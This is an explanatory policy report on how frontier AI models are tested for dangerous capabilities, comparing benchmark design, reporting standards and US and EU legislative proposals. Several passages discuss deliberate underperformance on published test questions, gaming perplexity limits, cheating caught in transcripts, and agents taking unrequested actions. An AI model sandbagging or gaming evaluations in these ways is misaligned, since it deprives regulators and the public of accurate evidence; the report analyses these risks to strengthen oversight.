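Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a piece of code to speed up. The model made it up to 190 times faster with the company's standard scaffold and up to 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about 8 hours to make the code 200 times faster and about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. By those estimates, the model could do a day's work with the standard scaffold and more than a week's with the experimental one.

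A test procedure can become outdated without anyone noticing. Anthropic discovered that its testing software limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time, though some newer models could handle a million. It reran the tests, and the new scores did not change its conclusions. If a shared test suite had contained the same limit, every company whose models could handle more text would have received an inaccurate result.

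Giving every model the same prompts can make a measurement less accurate. When Li and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests, using one fixed set of questions understated the ability by up to eight percentage points compared with choosing the best questions for each model.

A fixed scoring rule can also affect some models more than others. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, suggests that the few large increases in Astra's scores on dangerous-capability tests come from OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as successes. This rule makes a model look more capable the more often it refuses, and counting refusals as failures would have the opposite effect.

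Another problem is that a high score on the same test may reflect real skill in one model and a shortcut in another. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* explains that a model can solve some tasks on genetic sequences from simple features such as length, without understanding any biology.

A common suite could reduce the problem by testing each model with both the standard set-up and the best one available, and using the higher score. But a company that hopes for a low score has little reason to provide a better set-up. The testing body would need its own elicitation specialists and enough time with each model, which would make the suite slower and more expensive.

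### What the remedies cost

Regularly replacing some of the tasks (rotation) limits the damage from leaks and lets test designers make the suite harder as models improve. However, scores from different years can then no longer be compared directly, because a lower score might mean a weaker model or harder tasks. Designers usually handle this by keeping some tasks in both versions and using item response theory to put all the results on one scale.

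Anthropic uses a similar method to combine hundreds of benchmarks into a single index. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its position on the scale was very uncertain. Rotation therefore works only if someone keeps writing tasks at the level of the newest models, which in biology requires experts who are scarce.

New tasks are harder to prepare for. Some general benchmarks already update their questions constantly. Anthropic has entered Claude in live hacking competitions, where the organisers write challenges for human teams and Claude's results can be compared with theirs. Security flaws in real software are another source of new tasks.

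If each model gets fresh tasks, their difficulty is hard to control, and a company whose model gets an easier set in March would have an unfair advantage over one tested in June. The tasks may also be less varied than they appear. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview made 250 attempts starting from 50 types of crash, but almost every success relied on the same two flaws.

An expiry date would stop officials from relying on an obsolete test, but a fixed date is hard to choose. Anthropic's scores on Cybench rose from 60% to the maximum in about five months, so even a one-year limit could be too long. A better rule might retire a test once any model solves, say, 80% of it. Either rule requires a replacement to be ready. Otherwise, the regulator would have no test for the most capable models and would have to rely on judgement, as Anthropic did with its staff survey.

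Keeping test questions hidden is the best protection against leaks and against training a model to fail particular questions. The European Commission is buying private tests, and according to Axios, US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified benchmarking process. The protection weakens with use because testers have to show the questions to each model, often on its developer's computers.

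The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the test, including the answers and the grading. Anthropic found the errors in its Cybench grading because it could examine both the tasks and its model's answers. If only a regulator had access to a test, a similar error could make every model look less dangerous than it is, and nobody else could notice.

A regulator could recover some of this scrutiny by letting a few cleared outsiders inspect the hidden tasks and by publishing retired tasks that wouldn't help an attacker. Published questions would still be useful as a check. Suppose a suite has 100 published questions and 100 hidden ones of equal difficulty, and a model correctly answers 35 of the published questions but 60 of the hidden ones. Chance would very rarely produce a gap this large, so the regulator would have good reason to suspect the company had trained the model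 to fail the published questions. A large gap in the other direction would suggest that the published questions had leaked into the model's training data.

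## Can rules fix the procedure and leave the test open?

A procedural standard sets rules for how testers build, run or report an evaluation but lets them choose the content. It is a compromise between companies' own tests and a common suite. Appendix 3 of the EU Code works this way, and it binds the companies that have signed the Code. Most other procedural standards are voluntary, and several are still drafts.

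### What a reporting template reveals

STREAM is a checklist for reporting the results of question sets on chemical and biological weapons (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). Its eight authors, who include staff of METR, SecureBio and the research organisation GovAI, wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

The checklist has 28 items, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking. Each item earns a full point, half a point or nothing. The information must appear in the company's own report, so a human score published only in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count. A company can leave out hazardous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body.

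STREAM is a voluntary checklist. Reed and colleagues applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before STREAM, and found that the level of detail varied even within a single report. For o3, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable items on a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 on a set of long biological questions.

OpenAI's virology test of o3, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, illustrates what the template can add. The table covers the six parts of STREAM.

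| Part of STREAM | What OpenAI reported about the test | What full answers tell a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | No sample question | Who the attacker is, why the test is relevant and what score would rule the danger in or out |
| Test and marking | The model chose one answer to each question | How many questions there were, who checked the answers and how the format differs from the usual one |
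| Elicitation | No full account of the techniques | Which version the company tested, with which safeguards, and how hard it tried |
| Performance | A score with no labelled margin of error | Whether a difference between two models could be chance |
| Baseline | A human score | Who the people were and whether they took the same test |
| Interpretation | No result that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the company set its criteria in advance, how long it had to interpret the results and whether anyone disagreed |

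Two of these gaps matter most for the tie between o3 and o1. On a test of 350 questions, a score of 59% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so equal scores don't show that two models are equally able. With a warning about the easy format, readers would also have known that both models might have reached the test's ceiling, as SecureBio's harder version later suggested.

Even a report with full marks on STREAM would leave a lot hidden. STREAM doesn't require a company to list every test it ran, so the company could leave out a test with unwelcome results. Readers would learn which elicitation techniques the company used, but not what score a better technique would have produced. They would also have to take most of the answers on trust, since the outside body only vouches for the details the company withheld. This version of STREAM also doesn't cover red-teaming or uplift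 studies.

STREAM's biggest limit, which McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, is that a report can meet the standard even if the evaluation itself is "highly flawed", as long as an outside reader could find the flaws. They warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.

Signatories of the EU Code already have to give the AI Office much of the same information. The main benefit of STREAM is that independent scientists could read this information too, and they may notice mistakes that officials miss.

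### Guidance on running tests

In the US, most of the official guidance comes from CAISI, which by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its first draft, NIST AI 800-2, came out in January 2026 and covers automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary. They are for technical staff at AI developers, organisations that use AI and outside testers. They cover choosing a benchmark that fits the objective, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

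The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has already built on the draft in its own guidance for outside testers. Under that guidance, testers should define exactly what they want to measure before they choose a test, then record why the test measures it. If they adjust the prompts or marking rules, they should record each change and its effect. They should also check automatic marks against human judgement on a representative sample of answers.

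The network recognises that procedure can distort what a test measures. Testers who decide to automate the marking may drift towards testing abilities that a machine can easily mark, even if those aren't the abilities they care about. For instance, a multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge is much easier to mark than a practical plan, but it may be a poorer measure of the danger.

The guidance does not cover how to build a new evaluation or how to interpret the results, so a tester could follow every step and still have no basis for saying which score indicates a dangerous capability.

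NIST has since extended its guidance. One report offers a statistical method that often measures the uncertainty in a benchmark score more precisely, which NIST demonstrated with results from 22 leading models. Another publication recommends reading transcripts to catch cheating, which NIST defines as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for when AI agents, during training or testing, take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The practices include shutting down the activity and notifying the government.

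Human uplift studies are harder to standardise because the result depends on which volunteers take part, what they already know and how long they have. The centre published its first draft on these studies on 24 November, and comments are open until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the US government now uses for advanced AI.

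The UK is also relying on voluntary practice for now. The AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It wants to work with them on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards.

### Who sets the standards for testers?

Other standards cover the tester and its relationship with the company. Brundage (2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has responded with a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including the tester's access and independence. These conditions make it harder for a company to control the findings, but they don't determine which dangers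 the tester looks for.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) reports that its member companies use outside assessors "where appropriate" to confirm a result, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. In May 2026 OpenAI published recommendations on outside testing that it hopes will inform emerging standards. The company noted that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot that answers one question at a time, whereas current models use tools and work through many steps.

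These documents are not binding, but they may influence rules that are. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asked NIST in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) to add a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI to a planned testing standard, and offered its own four reports on members' practices as a source. The EU Code likewise defines best practice by what the leading providers accept. Rules drawn from companies' current practices will be workable, since companies already follow them, but they may rarely require anything the companies find inconvenient.

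Formal technical standards have made less progress. The European standards now in preparation don't cover the evaluation of general-purpose models. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Companies can be certified under it, but it contains no protocol for testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

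### A cheap screen before the expensive tests

A procedure can also determine which models need which tests. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a two-tier design. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published the study, but the views are the author's, not the Commission's. The study was mainly meant to help decide which models should count as having systemic risk.

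In the first tier, every general-purpose model undergoes fairly cheap benchmarks of general capabilities and quick tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control, the latter perhaps in conversations with simulated users. A model that scores below a minimum capability level and shows no warning signs normally needs no further safety tests.

A model goes on to the second tier if it scores above the minimum or is intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis. This tier consists of more rigorous tests for specific risks such as cyber offence and CBRN weapons.

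Screening models first could save a lot of money. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 100 models, and that the screen costs €5,000 per model and the full tests €500,000. Giving every model the full tests would cost €50 million. Screening all 100 and giving only ten the full tests would cost €5.5 million.

The weakness is that the system can miss a dangerous model at either tier. If the screen sends 80% of dangerous models to the second tier, and the tests there catch 90% of those, the whole system catches only 72%. Even a perfect second tier would raise this only to 80%. A regulator that set a minimum catch rate would have to apply it to both tiers together.

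Vanschoren's first-tier screen could miss a dangerous model. He points out that a model can do worse than the leading models on general benchmarks and still be dangerous. The screen includes quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, but none for cyber offence or CBRN weapons. A small model that was unusually good at biology might therefore never reach the second tier, unless its developer intended it for a high-risk field. Adding short biology and hacking tests to the screen would reduce this risk with little extra work.

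Cheating is less of a concern with a general screen than with tests for dangerous abilities, because a low score on the screen would put customers off.

The design is only partly procedural, since somebody has to choose the benchmarks and the minimum score. Vanschoren would have a group of experts from several disciplines set the minimum score. He suggests that the authorities review safety benchmarks every six months, as experts had already recommended for capability benchmarks, and let better methods replace them. He also wants public bodies to take an active part in defining the benchmarks, because safety tests lack common standards.

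### Agreeing the test plan in advance

The company could also write the test, with the regulator agreeing to the plan before anyone runs it. Under a US procedure called special protocol assessment, a drug company can ask the FDA to agree to a trial's design before the trial starts. The agency can later depart from the agreement only if the company consents or a substantial scientific issue about the drug's safety or effectiveness comes to light.

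In the invented case of the 40 practice break-ins, the company would send the AI Office its threat scenario, a description of the tasks, the model version, the number of attempts and the 50% threshold. Officials might reply that a criminal who can practise unnoticed would get more than one attempt, and ask for ten. Once both sides had agreed, the company would run the test and report any departure from the plan. It could no longer see both results, 25% and 55%, and then argue that only the 25% mattered.

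Having officials accept a company's test plan before testing begins would address two problems that a reporting template leaves open. The regulator would know which tests to expect, so it would notice a missing result. The company would know that officials accepted the design of an uplift study before spending money on it. Henry and Ottaviani's model of drug approval supports this approach, since both sides in the model do better when the regulator commits to its standard in advance.

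The EU Code stops short of this, since a signatory doesn't need the AI Office's approval for its risk tiers or its tests.

Reed and colleagues suggest a weaker version that needs no regulator. Companies would publish in advance what pattern of results would make them rate a model as more dangerous than expected. They could still revise these criteria as they learned more, but outsiders would be able to see the change and ask for the reason.

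A binding agreement would be harder to get right. If a new elicitation technique appeared a month after the agreement, the agreed tests might greatly underestimate the model's capabilities. The regulator would need a way to reopen the agreement, but if it could do so too easily, the company would lose the certainty that made the agreement worthwhile. Companies would also need to be free to add tests at short notice. OpenAI took a few days to discover that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and nobody could have negotiated a plan in that time.

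Officials would also have to understand the threat well enough to object to a bad plan. With so few companies to supervise, the AI Office could probably review their plans with far fewer specialists than it would need to write and maintain every test itself. But if it approved a weak plan because it lacked expertise, the company could later cite that approval in its defence.

### Is a good procedure enough?

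A company can run an excellent test of the wrong threat. As an example of good reporting, McCaslin and colleagues describe a small group of novices with about $15,000 who want to make a known biological agent. They assume that these novices are held back by a lack of specialised laboratory skill. Under that assumption, questions about solving laboratory problems are a reasonable test.

Suppose a company copies this scenario and tests a new model with several hundred expert-checked questions, strong elicitation, a fair human baseline and a threshold set in advance. The model falls well short of the threshold, and an independent evaluator repeats the test and gets the same result. The company could earn full marks under STREAM and follow all of the network's guidance. But if the model's real danger is that it helps trained biologists design a new agent, the test will have missed it.

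Procedural rules make this kind of mistake easier to find. STREAM requires the company to state who the attacker is, what they would misuse and which of the model's abilities would help them. A biologist who reads this can see that the company tested only for novices. But neither STREAM nor the network's guidance gives the biologist the power to make the company run another test.

The threshold raises the same difficulty. In their example, McCaslin and colleagues treat a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability, because STEM undergraduates score 60%. STREAM requires a company to justify its threshold briefly, but does not limit what the threshold can be. Two companies could choose 60% and 80%, give their reasons, and both get full marks.

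Good procedure can also create false confidence. Corporate Compliance Insights points to a warning about Goodhart's law in AI 200-2, NIST's draft framework for testing AI, on which NIST took comments until October 2026. Under Goodhart's law, a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. This applies to procedural rules too. A company that wants a high STREAM score can fill in every item without asking whether the test was worth running. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answers.

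The main defence of procedural rules is that rules about content go out of date faster. A 2025 rule requiring Cybench, or a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, would already be out of date, while a rule requiring companies to report their budget and show that a larger one makes little difference would still work.

Procedural rules also go out of date, though more slowly. STREAM's first version covers question sets, and the network's guidance leaves agent tests to other documents, although much of the concern is now about agents. Rules also take a long time to write. NIST released its draft on uplift studies more than two years after its institute signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

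The argument about ageing applies more strongly to tasks and settings than to threats. A criminal with basic skills breaking into company networks is as relevant a scenario now as in 2025, even though models have mastered many of that year's practice break-ins. A threshold defined by a real ability, such as getting a novice through a particular laboratory procedure, will also outlast one defined by a particular score. A regulator could therefore go further than the EU Code's four broad risks and set a minimum list of attackers and harms that every company must test for, while leaving the tasks, prompts and token budgets to the testers.

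## Who has proposed mandatory common tests, and how would they work?

Many recent proposals would make testing compulsory for frontier models, but very few would require every company to use the same test. Most let a regulator, private evaluators or the companies themselves choose the tasks, settings and pass mark.

### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on developers' own tests. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported, while both were still bills, that they would make major developers publish their policies for assessing and reducing risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach. Under such a law, the company in the invented example would publish its method, including the 40 practice break-ins and the 50% line. But these laws don't guarantee that a company's framework is adequate, according to *Responsible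 Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

Federal officials have been holding back models although Congress has not passed a law that sets out any tests. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration allowed a broad launch in July 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. ARI calls the criteria for such decisions "unspecified". The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the review rules are secret and that only established companies have read them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether officials use the same tests and thresholds for every company.

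China's security standard for generative AI looks more like a common test, because it sets requirements for question banks and pass rates. However, it mainly concerns the content of a model's answers, such as whether they include material the state prohibits, so a model could meet the standard and still be able to break into a company's network.

### Seven proposals compared

Four bills in the US Congress, none of which has become law, would go further than the state laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the oldest, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. The *FRONTIER Act* followed in the House in July 2026. The MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act came out in early December.

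The table also covers ARI's blueprint, Anthropic's June 2026 framework, and an EU taskforce that Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*.

| Proposal | Who writes the tests | Who runs them | Which models | What follows from a bad result | Who updates the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | The department, with outside assessors where feasible | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | A report to the company, but no ban | Department of Energy |
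| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developers and licensed private verifiers | Developers and verifiers | More than 10^26 operations; verifiers only for the largest developers | Corrective action; in an emergency, an order to suspend the model | Verifiers, under rules that officials review yearly |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator sets up the evaluation regime | Private verifiers | Advanced models, before release | No approval, so no release | Presumably the regulator |
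| SAFE AI Act draft | Government sets the safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Frontier models, before internal or external use | The Commerce Secretary can block release | Presumably the regulator |
| Anthropic's June framework | Developers | Developers; an independent evaluator reviews the findings | More than 10^25 operations, from companies with large AI revenue or research spending | Government can block or delay release | Presumably developers |
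| ARI's blueprint | Developers, above a government minimum; federal teams also test | Government first, perhaps private verifiers later | At least 10^26 operations, from companies that spend $100 million a year on training | Penalties; in an emergency, an order that a court must uphold | Developers, as the regulator revises the minimum |
| EU taskforce | Providers and other testers, to the taskforce's standards | Providers, the AI Office and outside evaluators | Models with systemic risk | The AI Office's existing powers | Taskforce revises the standards, perhaps yearly |

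### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

The Risk Evaluation Act is the only one of the four bills whose wording clearly suggests a common suite of tests. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme of "standardized and classified testing". Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, weights and training data. The department's red teams would have to match or exceed the methods real attackers are likely to use to get round safeguards. The EU Code has a similar rule on elicitation, but it has the provider describe the attacker, whereas under the Act the department would decide how skilled the attacker is.

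However, the bill contains no pass mark, so the results don't affect whether a developer may release a model. The developer may not release it without taking part in the programme and supplying the information, and breaking this rule would cost at least $1 million a day. If the model in the invented example solved all 40 break-ins, the department would send the company a report on the risks, and the company could release the model anyway. The bill doesn't specify whether the department has to finish testing before release.

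The main purpose of the tests is to give Congress evidence. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements, and then update its advice every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Gathering evidence before setting permanent rules makes some sense, since nobody yet agrees on the right thresholds and a few years of comparable results would help. *Review* (2025), from the blog Chemical Facility Security News, notes that the bill gives the department no direct regulatory power, but predicts that the scheme will turn into active regulation.

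The department would also have trouble deciding what to measure. The tests are supposed to estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. No test of a single model before release could measure the likelihood of such erosion well. The definition of loss of control covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which might include a coding agent that ignored a formatting request. Officials would have to narrow these definitions before they could write any test tasks.

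### Licensed verifiers with their own tests

The FRONTIER Act takes nearly the opposite approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it. The July text details how private verifiers would work.

Each large developer would publish a framework with its own risk thresholds and pay an outside auditor to check each year whether it follows the framework. The largest developers would also have to retain an "independent verification organisation", which would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

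To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan listing its benchmarks, metrics and methods and explaining how it would keep them up to date. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could grant the licence only after finding that every part of the plan was adequate and that the verifier was independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for all assessments, which could in principle include some common tests.

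Fathom, a supporter of the bill, praises it because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute" and lets verifiers compete to improve their methods. Competition could also weaken the tests, because the developer hires the verifier and could choose the licensed organisation whose tests suit its model best. If two companies chose different verifiers, the public might still be unable to compare their models.

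The bill partly guards against lenient verifiers. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if technology had made its methods obsolete. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a good reason to be strict, but they would lose their licences only after somebody discovered the failure, which could take years for a risk such as biological weapons.

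The test of acceptability is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. As an invented example, suppose two models each have a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion, an expected loss of $10 billion. One is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and the other $5 billion. Only the first is acceptable, even if both got identical scores on every dangerous-capability test. A fixed pass mark would be hard to combine with this rule.

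"Catastrophic risk" excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer would therefore find it harder to excuse dangerous answers by citing a competitor's model that gives them too, and evaluators' baseline would not rise with each new release.

The Under Secretary could raise the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations but apparently not lower it. If better methods let companies train equally dangerous models below that threshold, the bill would not cover them.

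The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, according to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. Breaking the transparency and reporting rules could bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised version is the least prescriptive of the three bills now under serious discussion and sets no binding federal safety standards.

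### Approval before release

The other two bills that Hashim and colleagues compare are the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verifiers would examine the models, as under the FRONTIER Act, so developers seeking the same licence might not face the same test.

The SAFE AI Act draft comes closer to a mandatory common test. The draft, from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. One public body could then give every company the same tasks, with the same number of attempts and the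 same threshold.

Common standards wouldn't guarantee this. If the standards set thresholds only in words, as companies' policies tend to, evaluators would still have to choose the tasks and the scores. They might reasonably choose different ones at each company, since they would know each model well and could tailor the elicitation to it.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies settle the threshold by agreeing on a common scale of hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each level. The scale would be based on how the US already classifies nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The agencies would publish it within six months and test it against real incidents. This would stop companies from using different definitions of "high" risk. However, a laboratory's biosafety level depends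 largely on which organisms it handles, and an AI model's abilities are much harder to list.

The SAFE draft's other problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most other measures would start after 18 months. Hashim considers this a very long wait, given how fast AI is advancing. Tests written now could well be saturated by then, so officials would have to write many of the tests shortly before the rules took effect.

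### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

The SAFE draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, officials would need a measure that stays comparable from year to year, but most tests of dangerous capabilities saturate too quickly to provide one.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as a possible measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

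Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each token before seeing it. For a passage of *N* tokens:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions. The test is cheap and needs no experts to write or mark tasks. It also shows small improvements, because it doesn't grade each task as pass or fail.

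Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make the model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to a perplexity limit could keep improving its model this way without ever reaching the limit.

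To stay under the limit, a company might game the test by training its model to spread its guesses more widely. This would raise the model's perplexity, making it look worse at prediction, and perhaps do little damage to its useful abilities.

Even honest testers need a common procedure to compare models. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability of 2^−200, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Because perplexity is calculated per token, the first model's is 2^2, or 4, and the second's is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, although they predicted the text equally well. Testers can correct for this by measuring per character instead. They would also have to agree on the passages and keep them out of training data.

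Perplexity is therefore better for tracking general progress than for finding a particular danger. It might help regulators decide which models to examine more closely, as in Vanschoren's two-tier design, but two models with equal perplexity could differ greatly in the information about viruses they can provide.

### What the companies have asked for

In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including common protocols for testing and independent assessment. Companies would also have to run alignment evaluations on each model before release. OpenAI also backed four California bills, on subjects including independent evaluation and auditor standards, and the governor signed two of them. The Next Web's account of the proposal doesn't mention who would write the common protocols.

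Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body in July.

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would leave developers to specify most of the testing. They would test whether their own models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, escape human control, or automate AI research. They would publish summaries, and at least one qualified independent evaluator would review the findings, Quartz reports. The government could block or delay a dangerous release, and fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue. An evaluator that only reviewed the company's findings might catch a badly run test but have no way to add one the company had left out.

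In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

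The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The automation of AI research, one of the four risks in the June framework, isn't on that list.

The word "imminent" could make test results much less useful. A dangerous-capability evaluation may show that a model could help someone make a weapon, but it rarely shows that anyone is about to try. A company could agree that its model had crossed a threshold and still argue that the government had no power to block the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to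 stop a dangerous release than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June.

### A government minimum that only rises

ARI would let developers keep writing their own frameworks, but the government would decide what is good enough. For each of five risk areas, a developer would explain how it tests for the risk, why those tests are sufficient and what result would make it act. Four of the areas are close to those in the EU Code, and the fifth is automated AI research.

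A regulator would then set minimum standards for every framework and review them periodically. It would use companies' published commitments, CAISI's technical analysis, independent research and its own examiners' findings. Companies could contribute evidence, but ARI says "input is different from authorship".

The examiners would do two jobs. *Compliance assurance* checks whether a company follows its framework. In the invented example, they would check that the company ran the 40 tasks and acted on the 50% line. *Adequacy assurance* checks whether the framework meets the federal minimum, and so whether 50% is a reasonable line. ARI would eventually let private verifiers help with compliance assurance but would never delegate adequacy assurance.

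The change would happen in three phases, and only in risk areas where the government had certified that enough good verifiers existed:

- In phase one, the government carries out every examination.
- In phase two, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer each examine the developer.
- In phase three, two verifiers examine the developer, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government.

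Federal examiners would still do some of the work in every area, so they kept their skills and could check the verifiers' results.

The minimum could only rise, which would prevent companies from weakening their policies together. If one company showed that a stronger safeguard was practical, the regulator could later require it of everyone. The rule could cause difficulties when a test saturates, as Anthropic's research tasks did. ARI allows a technical standard to be relaxed as the science improves, provided that the public is no less safe, so the regulator would have to show that any replacement test was at least as protective. That may be hard when the old test no longer gives useful information.

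ARI's emergency power is also limited. Senior officials could stop a model's development or use immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic's bill has a similar condition, but ARI relies on it less because each company's framework would have to include its own conditions for stopping. If the company and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the company should stop until they had settled the matter.

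In a letter to Senate leaders that September, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups made the simpler request that the government set binding standards and require independent audits. They did not ask for a single common test. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI, which is developing the European Commission's CBRN tests.

### A standards taskforce for the EU

In 2024, before the EU had a Code of Practice, Paskov and colleagues proposed a taskforce of independent researchers within either the scientific panel or an advisory forum, both of which the AI Act creates.

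The taskforce would help maintain a list of systemic risks and describe experiments that would show whether a model posed each one. It would publish standards for evaluations, vet outside evaluators, and audit the methods and results of both companies and the AI Office. It might revise the standards every 12 months, or sooner if the panel warned of a new risk.

This approach falls between a procedural standard and a common test suite. It describes an experiment that would show a risk, which is more specific than asking providers to use the "state of the art", but providers would still run their own evaluations.

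Appendix 3 of the Code requires three of the four qualities that Paskov and colleagues wanted evaluations to have: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It does not require the fourth, portability, which means that different organisations can easily run the same test on different models and computers. A common suite would depend on portability. Inspect provides much of the necessary software, but the Code created no body to choose or maintain the tests.

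Paskov and colleagues also explain how their plan could backfire. Extra procedures might discourage new evaluators from entering a field that is already short of them, and leave existing ones less time to experiment. Official standards might make people think the risks were under control, which would be hard to check because nobody has a good way to measure how well such standards work.

### Could governments do the work?

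The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a plan that would require a government assessment before a frontier model is released. It argues that the requirement would be worth little if CAISI couldn't test well, so the centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

The bills differ widely in funding. The Risk Evaluation Act provides no new money, even though the Department of Energy would have to start within 90 days. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. That is comparable to the UK institute's budget. The UK's experience suggests that a government can build a capable team, although the UK institute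 doesn't have to examine every release or defend its verdicts in court.

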